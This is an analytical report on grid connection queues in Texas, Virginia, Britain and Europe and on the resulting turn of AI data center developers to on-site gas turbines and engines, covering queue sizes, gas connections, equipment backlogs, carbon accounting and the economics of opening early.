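Requests for 474 GW in Texas, where record peak demand is 85.5 GW, cannot all be serious. A developer who has not settled on a site can apply in several places and keep whichever connection comes first. Texas now requires applicants to disclose any "substantially similar" requests. Ohio Power's pipeline fell by more than half once large customers had to make financial commitments, which suggests that many applicants withdraw when applying becomes expensive. Some of those who left may have had real projects, though, and been unable to afford the terms.

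Few of the Texas requests have become working data centers so far. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker based on ERCOT's slides, shows that by March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW of large customers to energize and had observed 3.9 GW operating. Most of the queue is too new to have been built, so these figures do not show that the rest is speculative. ERCOT's recent forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT says the influx of data centers has made those forecasts wrong, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

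Weak applications delay strong ones because planners have to study both. Poor paperwork can also cause delays. Developers must supply computer models of how their sites will behave on the grid, and only about 18% of the first 290 models ERCOT reviewed were acceptable when initially submitted.

Real projects can also reserve more than they use. Dominion had 9.8 GW of data center capacity under service agreements in July 2025, about two and a half times the 4 GW its data centers drew at their combined peak that year. Some of those sites were still adding computers, but Blackwell treats such a gap as normal and forecasts only 16.6 GW of demand by 2046 against the 47 GW then under contract. If Dominion has to hold grid capacity for the full contracted amount, later applicants may be waiting for capacity that earlier applicants reserved but will never need.

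### Is the grid the reason for the gas?

The best evidence for the developers' claim is how much they are willing to pay to avoid the wait. Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators for its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, because the wait for grid power was long, even though the generators cost far more to run than a large grid-connected plant, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. If xAI had simply preferred gas, it would have had little reason to choose such expensive generators.

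Analysts who follow the industry, including BloombergNEF, mostly agree. In *US Grid Constraints*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) find that the grid still supplies most US data centers but cannot add capacity fast enough. They expect on-site power to supply well over half of new data centers from 2028. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of power companies and data center operators, 72% considered power and grid capacity very or extremely challenging. Such surveys partly record what the industry already says about itself, so they are weaker evidence than xAI's spending.

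Texas has both the longest queue and the most planned on-site gas, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that grid delays lead developers to plan on-site gas. Texas also has a reputation for quick permits, which would attract developers of gas plants even without grid delays.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found that growth in data center demand is the main reason the region's power supply is tight and its prices are high, according to Quartz. This supports the developers' claim that power is scarce, but it also means their own demand is the main cause. In Texas, regulators and people in the industry suspect that much of the queue is speculative, Inside Climate News reports, so the shortage there may be smaller than it appears from the requests.

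BloombergNEF found more than enough chip manufacturing under way to meet demand, according to Latitude Media. That makes it more plausible that a shortage of power, rather than chips, is holding data centers up.

The main argument against the developers is that the grid is short of power only some of the time. Planners size it for peak demand, so some plants and lines have spare capacity for most of the year. A data center that could cut its use or switch to batteries when supply is tightest would need much less new generation and fewer new lines. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, find pockets of excess generating capacity across the country and place a high value on ways of supplying power in "the grid's most constrained hours and locations." They still expect growth in data center demand to exceed what the grid can supply.

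ERCOT accepts the argument in its new rules. A large customer can use part of the grid before the full upgrades are complete if it lets ERCOT reduce its consumption when local lines are overloaded. ERCOT would be unlikely to offer this if the lines were full all year.

Flexibility could spare a developer the wait for new power plants and long-distance lines, but a flexible data center still needs a substation and transformers. At Dominion, the stage that includes them takes about three years. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, so even a flexible data center in Northern Virginia would probably miss that schedule unless the equipment arrived faster.

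A developer can also build a gas plant to improve its chances of getting a grid connection. Under the same Texas rules, on-site generation reduces the transmission capacity a customer needs, which makes a large site easier to connect. Some of the plants planned in Texas may therefore be part of applications to join the grid.

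## Grid queues and gas connections in Britain and continental Europe

BloombergNEF's list includes 16 GW of planned gas plants outside the United States, and only part of that can be in Britain and continental Europe. Still, European records also show the pressure behind the American plans. British developers appear to wait longer for grid connections than developers in Northern Virginia, and they made about three times as many enquiries to the gas networks in 2025 as in 2024. In March 2026 a data center near Dublin began running entirely on its own gas turbines.

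### Britain's electricity queue

The regulator Ofgem counts customers as part of Britain's connection queue once they hold a contract to draw power. The queue grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), Ofgem's consultation on reforming connections. Nearly all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission network, where contracts rose from 17 GW to 97 GW. Ordinary businesses seldom connect to that network, so most of the new applicants must be planning very large sites.

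Data centers make up about 73 GW of the queue, across about 315 projects. Of these, 206 have requested at least 100 MW each and make up 93% of the data center capacity. The 40 largest have each requested 500 MW or more. Hydrogen plants, industry and transport account for most of the remaining demand.

Ofgem published a newer count on December 7, 2026. Campbell reports that it identified 75.8 GW of data centers in 373 projects. Capacity had grown by less than 4% while the number of projects rose by 18%, so either the new projects are small or Ofgem has become better at finding small ones.

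Very little of the capacity in the queue exists yet. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) compares the queue with the 2 GW of data centers connected in 2025 and the 8.7 GW that the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, forecasts for 2036. The government's target is 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, which *The Data Centre Covenant* (HM Treasury, 2026) estimates the UK needs to protect its national interest.

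| What the figure measures | Capacity | Year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers connected to the grid | 2 GW | 2025 | Anthony at GridteamAI |
| AI capacity the government says it needs | 6 GW | 2030 | HM Treasury |
| Part of the queue due to connect | 8.2 GW | By 2030 | Campbell |
| NESO's forecast of connected data centers | 8.7 GW | 2036 | Anthony at GridteamAI |
| All data centers in the queue | 75.8 GW | December 2026 | Campbell |

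NESO evidently does not expect even the scheduled projects to connect on time. If they did, Britain would have about 10 GW of connected data centers by 2030, more than the 8.7 GW NESO forecasts for 2036. NESO also expects that 8.7 GW to use only 23.5 TWh in 2036, 31% of what it could draw running at full capacity all year. Dominion sees a similar gap in Virginia between the capacity that data centers reserve and the power they use.

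Ofgem has its own reasons to doubt that the whole queue will be built. At an average cost of £9.5 million per megawatt, building all 73 GW would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's yearly economic output. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. The two sums are not directly comparable, because construction would take many years, but it is hard to see who would pay for a British program on that scale.

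Much of the excess arises because joining the queue costs little, while land becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some applicants are property firms or landowners that intend to sell their sites. Such a firm can apply for several sites and make a good return by selling one. Between May 2024 and August 2025, at least 9 GW of projects in the transmission queue also switched from batteries to data centers. Ofgem is now considering a returnable fee to discourage weak applications.

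### How long the wait is

Estimates of the British wait vary widely. *Why Gas-Powered Data Centres Could Soon Be Coming To Britain* (Vickers, 2026) cites an average of around nine years from the energy consultancy Ember, which finds this longer than in many other countries. *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*, from the technology trade body techUK, gives a maximum of eight years, while the gas networks' trade body says up to 15. Ember's average is higher than techUK's maximum, so these bodies must be measuring different things. Both trade bodies also have members who benefit if the problem looks serious.

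Ofgem's schedule is better evidence. Only 8.2 GW of the 75.8 GW, or 11%, has a connection date by 2030. Some of the other projects would not be ready by then anyway, but a developer who could open in 2028 and gets a date in the 2030s has a reason to look for another source of power. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, also reports that Nscale cannot get enough grid power for a site billed as the UK's largest AI supercomputer.

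Anthony at GridteamAI offers electricity prices as another explanation for why so little of the queue has been built. In the second half of 2025, very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour. That was the highest price among 14 European countries, about twice the median and three and a half times the French price. High prices surely put off some investors, but most of the queue formed in 2024 and 2025, and few of those projects could have opened by now whatever the price of electricity. Expensive grid power also gives developers already committed to Britain another reason to consider gas.

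### The turn to the gas network

Ofgem's *Connect Update* (June 2026) noted a rise in applications to join the gas network. Ofgem understood the main cause to be data centers that wanted to start operating before they got an electricity connection. The gas networks had about 117 active cases, from first enquiries to formal applications, mostly on the lower-pressure local networks.

The gas industry had published similar figures in April. According to World Pipelines' *Data centre gas connections enquiries surge amid electricity grid queues*, the trade body Future Energy Networks counted 113 enquiries from data center developers over 2024 and 2025. The networks were processing 46 applications, and seven more had secured a connection. A new gas connection typically takes six months to two years, usually less than it takes to build the data center.

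The gas queue shares some of the electricity queue's faults. New Power's *Gas networks claim data centre connection inquiries tripled in 2025* points out that some enquiries are speculative and several may concern the same site. Approvals have also been slower than the headlines suggest. Argus' *UK data centres request more links to the gas grid* (2025) reported that the networks approved six connections in the year to August 2025, so the seven secured by the following April may include only one new approval.

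The figure of seven is uncertain, because Cadent, one of the local gas networks, told Vickers in early 2026 that it alone had signed nine agreements with data centers in the past year. Future Energy Networks probably defines "secured" more strictly, but it may also have left out some agreements.

Developers want gas for different purposes. National Gas, which runs the high-pressure network, had received eight enquiries, seven of them for sites in the south of England. It understood that these developers were considering gas as their only source of power until they got a grid connection, and as backup afterwards. Howard Forster, Cadent's chief operating officer, suspects that many would want both connections in any case. He says that, like other large industrial users, they look for resilience from the start rather than in response to a delay. If he is right, some demand for gas connections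 would remain even if grid connections were faster, although many of the plants might then run for only a few hours a year.

Gas companies stand to gain from data centers, which are large new customers at a time when Britain plans to use less gas. National Gas' *Reliable, scalable gas connections for data centre demand* markets a gas connection to developers as a faster route to power. Ofgem's figures come from the gas networks, so they do not independently confirm the trade body's count, but Ofgem has accepted that the rise is real and that the electricity queue is the main reason for it.

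### What seven connections could mean for 2030

The seven secured connections have a combined capacity of 15.4 TWh of gas, which Future Energy Networks compares to heating 1.3 million homes. The 15.4 TWh is almost certainly an annual amount, because it works out at about 11,800 kilowatt-hours per home, close to what a typical British household burns in a year.

Anthony at GridteamAI converts it into electricity and compares the result with the government's clean power target:

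1. The engines and turbines that fit on a data center site turn perhaps 40 to 50% of the energy in gas into electricity.
2. At that efficiency, 15.4 TWh of gas makes between 6.2 and 7.7 TWh of electricity (15.4 × 0.4 and 15.4 × 0.5).
3. Under the Clean Power 2030 target, unabated gas (gas burned without capturing the carbon dioxide) should supply less than 5% of Great Britain's electricity in a year of typical weather.
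4. One of NESO's two pathways for meeting the target has 18.1 TWh of unabated gas power in 2030.
5. The seven connections could therefore produce between 34% and 43% as much gas power as that pathway contains for the whole country.

All the data centers in the UK took 4.5 TWh from the grid in 2024. Seven large sites with gas connections could generate more than that if they ran all year, producing an average of 100 to 125 MW each.

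These are upper limits. The networks have secured the connections, but the developers may never build the plants. The 15.4 TWh is also described as a capacity, so it is probably the most gas the sites could take, and they could use far less. If all seven plants served only as backup and ran at full power for 100 hours a year, they would generate less than 0.1 TWh, which is less than 1% of the 18.1 TWh. Whether the plants are the main supply or a backup therefore affects the result much more than the assumed efficiency does.

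It is also unclear whether the 6.2 to 7.7 TWh would count toward the 18.1 TWh or add to it. NESO may have left out data centers that never connect to the grid. If so, the pathway's gas plants would still run as planned, and the data centers' plants would add to their output.

If all of the plants ran continuously and new connections matched the average size of the first seven, it would take 17 to 21 connections in total to generate 18.1 TWh. The additional 10 to 14 could come from the 46 applications in progress, but it seems unlikely that that many plants will be running continuously by 2030.

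### Which gas plants count toward the target

A plant's effect on the official clean power figures depends partly on whether it uses its heat. The energy department's published method for measuring progress includes power stations, small-scale generation and "non-CHP autogeneration." Autogeneration is electricity that a business makes for itself, and a CHP (combined heat and power) plant also uses the heat from its engine or turbine. A data center's gas engine that supplies only electricity therefore counts as gas power, even if none of that electricity reaches the grid.

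The department leaves out most gas-fired CHP plants, counting only those that belong to a major power producer. Officials chose this rule in December 2024, reasoning that CHP plants do not exist mainly to make electricity and that their emissions already fall under industry's share of the national carbon budget. That makes sense for a chemical works that needs steam all day and generates some electricity as a by-product.

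Data centers already have more heat than they need, but a developer could use the heat from a gas engine to run an absorption chiller for cooling or pipe it to nearby homes. Either arrangement might qualify a plant as combined heat and power (CHP) and exclude it from BloombergNEF's count, even though its main purpose was to power computers. This is a realistic possibility because Argus reported that the gas connections requested by data centers were most likely for combined-cycle or CHP plants. A combined-cycle plant would count, since it uses its exhaust heat to make more electricity.

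The plant would emit the same amount of carbon dioxide under either label, and the national carbon budget would still include it. But the government could claim to have met its target of getting at least 95% of Britain's electricity from clean sources while leaving a growing part of the country's gas power out of the calculation. It could prevent this by counting any CHP plant whose main customer is a data center.

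### What the British government allows

Ministers have tried to keep both the 2030 target and the data centers. In January 2026, energy minister Michael Shanks told a parliamentary committee that the government would not want unabated gas after 2030 but was "open to how a self-build model might work." An adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants to drop the target, told Vickers that using gas temporarily would be pragmatic. Labour MP Polly Billington called reliance on gas "outdated" and blamed it for the industry's energy bills.

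The government went further in October 2026 with the Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary set of tests covering electricity bills, local benefits, the environment, jobs and security. Data centers that the government considers strategic can get faster access to the grid if they pass. According to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), "exceptionally strategic" sites will also be able to use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, as bridge power while they wait for a grid connection.

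Kat Jones, whose group Action to Protect Rural Scotland coordinates campaigns against data centers, thinks the tests are too weak. In *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026), she says other countries are cracking down on the largest data centers while the UK is "rolling out the red carpet." How much gas the exception permits will depend on how many sites ministers call exceptionally strategic and whether they set a date for the turbines to stop.

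In March 2026 the UK government let the developer of a proposed 300 MW gas-powered campus at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire apply for permission as nationally significant infrastructure, so a minister rather than the local council will decide. In Cardiff, a developer has proposed a temporary 49.9 MW gas plant, just below the size that would need the Welsh government's approval, according to DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant for Cardiff data center*.

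A developer planning a private electricity network may also need licenses under the Electricity Act 1989 to generate, distribute and supply power. Texas developers face fewer such steps, which may be one reason Britain has many enquiries and few plants. When Vickers was writing, Global Energy Monitor knew of no British data center that used gas as its main source of power.

### Ireland

Data centers in Ireland used 6,969 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 22% of the national total, according to DeSmog's *Inside the Plot to Cover Europe with Gas-Powered AI Data Centres*. In Britain, the share is about 2.5%. EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, in effect stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in 2022 and did not expect to resume before 2028.

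In March 2026, Pure Data Centre Group switched on a Dublin data center powered by gas turbines and batteries, with no grid supply. Digitalisation World's *Data centres and the challenge of access to affordable and sustainable power* describes it as the first of its kind in Europe. The site's turbines can produce 90 MW. Running at full power all year, they would generate about 790 gigawatt-hours, equal to 11% of the electricity Irish data centers used in 2024.

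AVK, which built the power plant with Pure, says the turbines could burn renewable fuel made from vegetable oil. For now they burn natural gas, and neither company has given a date for switching. Irish rules require new grid-connected data centers to match much of their electricity use with renewable power, but this site is off-grid, and the option to burn renewable fuel does little for the climate until somebody buys the fuel.

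### Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden

Most of the evidence for on-site gas power in Germany comes from companies selling the equipment. A representative of MWM, a gas engine maker owned by Caterpillar, told DeSmog in March 2026 that "actual projects" were taking shape in Germany and the UK. The representative said MWM was working on many European projects of up to 100 MW each, and that these had become more concrete over the previous year, but named no sites or customers, so the number in Germany is unclear.

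Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 is an obstacle to these plans. It required data centers to cover half of their electricity use with renewable power from 2024 and all of it from 2027. An operator that relies mainly on a gas engine could hardly comply unless it were allowed to offset the engine's output by buying renewable power elsewhere.

The Dutch grid is so congested that many large users cannot get new capacity, which would seem to favor on-site gas. But national planning rules keep the largest data centers out of most of the country, which limits the number of sites that would need a 100 MW plant. DeSmog reports that Microsoft and Google have faced criticism for not telling the Dutch government how much energy their existing data centers there use.

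Long grid waits lead to gas plants only where gas is easy to get, and in most of Sweden it is not. The country's main gas pipeline serves only the southwest, so a developer in the north, where power is cheap and land is plentiful, would have no pipeline to connect to. Swedish developers can still face a wait for the grid, but switching to gas would usually mean bringing in liquefied gas by ship or truck. It would also mean giving up some of the cleanest grid power in Europe, since Sweden gets nearly all of its electricity from hydropower, nuclear plants and wind.

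### European rules and the price of carbon

The European Union had not settled its rules for gas at data centers by April 2026. DeSmog reported that month that the EU was preparing a scheme for rating data centers' sustainability and a law likely to cover renewable energy at the sites. The ratings would depend on data that many operators have not provided. Only 36% of Europe's data centers submitted any data for a 2025 European Commission report on their energy use.

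Carbon pricing already applies to large gas plants at data centers in the EU and the UK. Each runs an emissions trading system in which a site must hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Both systems cover sites whose combustion equipment can burn more than 20 MW of fuel. The 90 MW plant in Dublin needs about 180 to 225 MW of gas at full power, far above that threshold.

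The carbon price is probably too low to stop a developer in a hurry from using gas. Burning gas releases roughly 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat, or 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity at the efficiencies used above. At an illustrative price of €70 a tonne, allowances would add €28 to €35 to each megawatt-hour of electricity. That is at most a fifth of what very large users in Ireland were paying for grid power in late 2025, the equivalent of about £150 per megawatt-hour. Gas-fired power stations on the grid also need allowances, so the carbon price gives a developer no particular reason to prefer their power to its own gas generation.

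Emissions trading systems cap the number of allowances, so a data center that buys them leaves fewer for everyone else, and some other factory or power station has to emit less. The United States has no national equivalent. A European gas plant may therefore add less to total emissions than the same plant in Texas, provided governments do not respond to higher prices by issuing more allowances.

### What the turbine makers expect

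Sales staff at several equipment makers told DeSmog that Europe would follow the United States. They were speaking in Brussels in March 2026, at a conference on energy for data centers that their companies had helped sponsor. Francesco Ciccola of Mitsubishi Power Aero predicted "a wake-up call for the EU," though he later said he had been describing the market, not advocating a policy. A representative of the British company Langley Holdings expected Europe to follow more slowly, because more people would object to the emissions.

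These forecasts come from people who sell gas equipment, and none of them gave DeSmog a figure for European orders. MWM's account of its own projects is more informative than the predictions because a company knows what it is working on, but it is also unverified.

Neal Kalita, who is responsible for power and energy at the large data center operator NTT, was among those who objected. He told the conference, "No planet, no data centre." Nicolás González Casares, a member of the European Parliament's energy committee, said there was a real risk that data centers would turn to gas and that Europe could not allow it. Oliver Hayes of the campaign group Global Action Plan saw the manufacturers' confidence as a sign that governments were indifferent to the climate.

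Jill McArdle of Beyond Fossil Fuels objected on economic grounds, saying the war between the United States and Iran had shown how exposed Europe is to expensive imported fuel. This objection is stronger in Europe than it would be in Texas, which produces its own gas. In Britain, North Sea production in 2025 was 75% below its peak, and in November 2026 the government introduced a bill to end new exploration licenses. A British data center that relied on gas for ten years would probably buy more and more of it from abroad.

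Manufacturers also told DeSmog that their global order backlogs run to 2030. A British developer might get a gas connection within two years and then wait another two for a turbine. That second wait would cancel much of the time saved by connecting to the gas network instead of the grid, unless the developer could find an engine or a secondhand turbine sooner.

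## How on-site gas plants work and what an early start is worth

The gas plants that use the least fuel take the longest to build, so developers in a hurry mostly buy less efficient equipment. They also pay for spare machines and batteries, because an off-grid site has no other supply if its plant fails, and often for a pipeline. This makes their electricity expensive, but developers accept it because they expect to earn far more by opening early. They are probably right if they sell AI services directly, but the case is weaker for companies that only rent out computers.

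### The machines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant then releases the exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This makes the plant 50 to 80% more efficient, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, which Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) wrote for SemiAnalysis. Large combined-cycle plants convert more than 60% of the energy in gas into electricity, so simple-cycle turbines should convert roughly 33 to 40%.

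Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines fixed to the ground, with a generator on the shaft. They can reach full power in 5 to 10 minutes. Industrial turbines, designed for use on the ground, cost less to service but need about 20 minutes to start. Piston engines work like car engines, but one that produces 11 MW can be more than 45 feet long. Developers can also rent turbines and engines mounted on trucks.

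A fuel cell makes electricity without burning the gas. It strips out the hydrogen and combines it with oxygen through a ceramic layer, a process that also produces water and carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, an American company, makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers have ordered. Each stack of cells wears out after five or six years.

Most of the figures below come from Pandey and colleagues. The prices are for complete installations.

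| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Time to deliver and install | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | About 400 MW per gas turbine | Over 60% | 4–6 years | About $2,500 |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 33–40% | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 33–40% | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | About 40% | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
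| Truck-mounted turbine or engine | Up to about 30 MW | Same as the machine it carries | Weeks, if one is free to rent | Usually rented |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | 49–57% | Weeks to install, after manufacture | $3,000–4,000 |

The combined-cycle price is the least certain. It is an analyst's estimate for US turbine orders from October 2025. Utility Dive reported that Scott Strazik, chief executive of the turbine maker GE Vernova, called the estimate "a practical illustration of where the market is today." The price most likely covers a finished plant, because turbines alone cost much less. The figure of 4 to 6 years from planning to operation comes from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

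Piston engines turn about 40% of the energy in their gas into electricity, based on one gas contract. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to a campus called Nexus Hubbard. That is enough for about 750 MW of engines, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), also written for SemiAnalysis. The 40% figure assumes the normal energy content of American gas.

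Most of the prices date from the end of 2025 and are probably too low now. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt of gas equipment to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). The total cost of a plant should have risen by less, because equipment is only part of it.

### Why the backlog favors less efficient machines

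GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power dominate the market for large turbines. By July 2026 GE Vernova had 116 GW of orders and reservations, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). The company is expanding its factories' capacity from 20 GW a year to 30 GW a year by 2030, according to EUCI, a training company for the power industry. At 20 GW a year, the backlog would take almost six years to build. In the second quarter GE Vernova shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW.

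Turbine manufacturers have good reason to expand cautiously. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, during an earlier boom in power plant construction, but less than 10 GW a year between 2017 and 2022. To build more turbines, manufacturers would also need more blades, and four companies make nearly all the turbine blades produced in the West. These companies also supply jet engine makers. Pandey and colleagues think the blade makers would lose the most if they expanded for an AI boom that then ended.

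Data centers compete with utilities for these turbines, but utilities are much less interested in piston engines. Engine makers have also been more willing to expand. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, had a yearly capacity of 3.5 GW in 2025 and plans to nearly triple it by 2030, to around 10 GW. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers in September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier, and found that new orders had shifted sharply toward engines.

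Some of the resulting purchases look odd for a power plant. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of 46 data centers planning their own power, found refurbished industrial turbines, engines from a company that usually supplies cruise ships, and a $1.25 billion order placed with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. A 306 MW plant for Meta in Ohio combines three models of turbine with one model of small piston engine. Mixed fleets are harder to maintain, so Meta's supplier, Williams, probably bought whatever it could get soonest.

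Buyers can get a turbine sooner by buying someone else's delivery slot. One buyer paid 16% more than the slot's original price, or 46% more including all costs. Some sellers had ordered turbines without having a data center to use them, so part of the backlog is as speculative as the grid queues.

The rush for turbines may be easing. Strazik told investors in October that orders and reservations had slowed (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). But GE Vernova still expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, up from its July target of 125 GW (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*). A slower quarter therefore does little to help a developer who needs a turbine in 2028.

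### Spare machines

The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, so an average customer loses power for about six hours a year. It is this reliable because it has thousands of generators, and when one fails, others replace its output. An off-grid data center must get similar reliability from one plant, so it needs a spare generator for breakdowns and usually another for maintenance.

Pandey and colleagues give three designs for sites that draw 200 MW:

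- 26 piston engines of 11 MW each, for a total of 286 MW
- 9 aircraft-derived turbines of 30 MW each, for a total of 270 MW
- the mixed plant for Meta in Ohio, with 306 MW

These plants have 35 to 53% more capacity than their sites use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a wider range of 30 to 70% in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A hot climate can require one or two more turbines, because turbines lose power in hot air.

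Smaller machines need less spare capacity, which partly makes up for their lower efficiency. A site with three 400 MW turbines would lose a third of its supply if one failed, while a site with 100 engines of equal size would lose 1%. But having more machines means more upkeep. A 2 GW plant built from 5 MW engines has 400 of them before spares, and each needs servicing every few months.

For a data center that draws 1 GW at its peak, including cooling, the arithmetic is:

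1. With 30 to 70% extra, the developer installs between 1.3 and 1.7 GW.
2. If the site drew its full 1 GW all year, it would use 8.76 TWh.
3. The plant could generate between 11.4 and 14.9 TWh, so its capacity factor would be between 59 and 77%.
4. If the site drew 80% of its peak on average, the capacity factor would fall to between 47 and 62%.

The 60% industry average that Day and Chediak use is therefore reasonable, though it could be a little high for a site with many spares. At these ratios, the 165 GW of plants planned in the US could serve between 97 and 127 GW of demand, which is less than the 147 GW of growth BloombergNEF forecasts.

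Published ratios of generating capacity to computing load can overstate the number of spares. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers, an excess of 64%. Most of the excess powers cooling and other equipment, and Pandey and colleagues attribute only 10 to 17% to spares.

Some developers also accept more interruptions. Meta aims for many of its own AI data centers to have power 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of outages a year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A company training an AI model can save its progress and resume after an outage, but a company using one to answer customers' questions loses sales unless it can move the work to another site.

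### Fast swings in demand

AI training makes an off-grid plant harder to run because power demand can change faster than any gas turbine can respond. Thousands of chips work in step, drawing more power while they calculate and less while they exchange data, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* explains. The IEA found a block of computers whose demand rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, according to New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*.

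On a large grid, the spinning mass of many generators absorbs some of any sudden change in demand. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out the shafts of turbines and generators. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the swings. Other sites use flywheels, or synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that steady the voltage.

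Batteries have become a substantial part of these plants. Liberty Energy's chief financial officer said in July 2026 that battery capacity averaged half of gas capacity across the data center clients the company supplies with power. Fuel cells have no spinning parts and respond slowly, so they need supercapacitors, devices that store a little energy and release it almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the 2.45 GW fuel cell plant planned for Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 MW.

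### The gas supply

A plant running 1 GW of engines needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, an estimate scaled up from the Nexus Hubbard contract. The developer usually has to buy firm service, which guarantees a daily quantity, because pipeline companies can cut off customers on cheaper contracts when demand is high. Firm service does not help if the pipeline fails, so some sites also need a second pipeline or a store of liquefied gas.

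Contracts like these are better evidence of a serious project than a pipeline on a map. Nexus Hubbard's developer has applied for a permit to run 5,230 MW of engines but has contracted for only about a seventh of the gas they would burn. It may sign more contracts later, or may have asked for a larger permit than it needs.

Pipelines are easier to build in Texas because a line that stays within the state needs approval mainly from the state regulator. One developer there has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. But a private pipeline company cannot force landowners to sell, so one refusal can mean a new route.

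The pipeline for Project Jupiter in New Mexico was due to open in August 2026 but still had no approved route when that date passed. The pipeline company now promises gas in February 2027, while Holbrook and colleagues expect it in April or May. So a developer can have all its generators on site and still wait most of a year for fuel.

### What the electricity costs

Pandey and colleagues find that on-site power is often much more expensive than grid power, mainly because of the spare machines. The rough estimate below shows how large the difference could be. It takes Holbrook and colleagues' cost of about $5 billion for a plant at a 1 GW off-grid data center and spreads it over the plant's working life with a 10% return. It assumes that the site uses 8.76 TWh a year, gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, maintenance costs $10 per megawatt-hour, and grid power costs $80 per megawatt-hour,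 which is close to the average for American industry.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | Plant runs for 15 years | Plant runs for 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and financing | $75 | $180 |
| Gas | $35 | $35 |
| Maintenance | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $120 | $225 |
| Premium over grid power at $80 | $40 | $145 |
| Premium for a full year | $350 million | $1.3 billion |

Most of the premium is the cost of the plant, so the premium depends heavily on how long the plant runs. The four-year case is pessimistic because it assumes the equipment is worthless afterward, although the owner could sell it or keep it as backup. Fuel efficiency matters much less. At $4 gas, using a combined-cycle plant instead of the engines would save roughly $12 per megawatt-hour, or about $100 million a year, but could delay the opening by years.

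### What an early start is worth

Pandey and colleagues estimate that a company renting out AI computers can take in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening a 200 MW site six months early would bring in $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Cleanview gives the same range, probably from the same source. Holbrook and colleagues give a much higher figure, $100 billion per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90%.

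The lower of the two SemiAnalysis estimates is what a cloud company earns by renting out computers. The higher is what an AI developer such as Anthropic could earn by selling access to its models, if it used the whole gigawatt to serve paying customers. A site used to train future models earns nothing immediately. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and was an early advocate of on-site gas, so its figures probably lean optimistic.

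Even the lower estimate is far above the premium for on-site power. If revenue is $11 billion a year, the premium is 3% of revenue when the plant runs for 15 years and 12% when it runs for four. If revenue is $100 billion a year, the premium for a plant that runs for four years is just over 1%.

But revenue overstates the value of opening early, because the company must also pay for the building and the chips. A data center with its own power plant now commonly costs more than $20 billion per gigawatt, not including the tenant's computers. Suppose a cloud company spends $8 billion of its $11 billion in annual revenue on everything except the premium. Its annual profit is $3 billion with grid power and $1.7 billion with a plant that runs for four years, so opening early is still worthwhile.

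The time saved also depends on the machine. A grid connection from Dominion in Northern Virginia takes 45 to 54 months, while piston engines take 15 to 24 months, so a data center using them could open about two to three years sooner. A new combined-cycle plant would probably save no time. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster for data centers at scale, because turbines are in short supply. That objection applies less to piston engines, but their delivery times would also lengthen if everyone ordered them.

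### If computing prices fall

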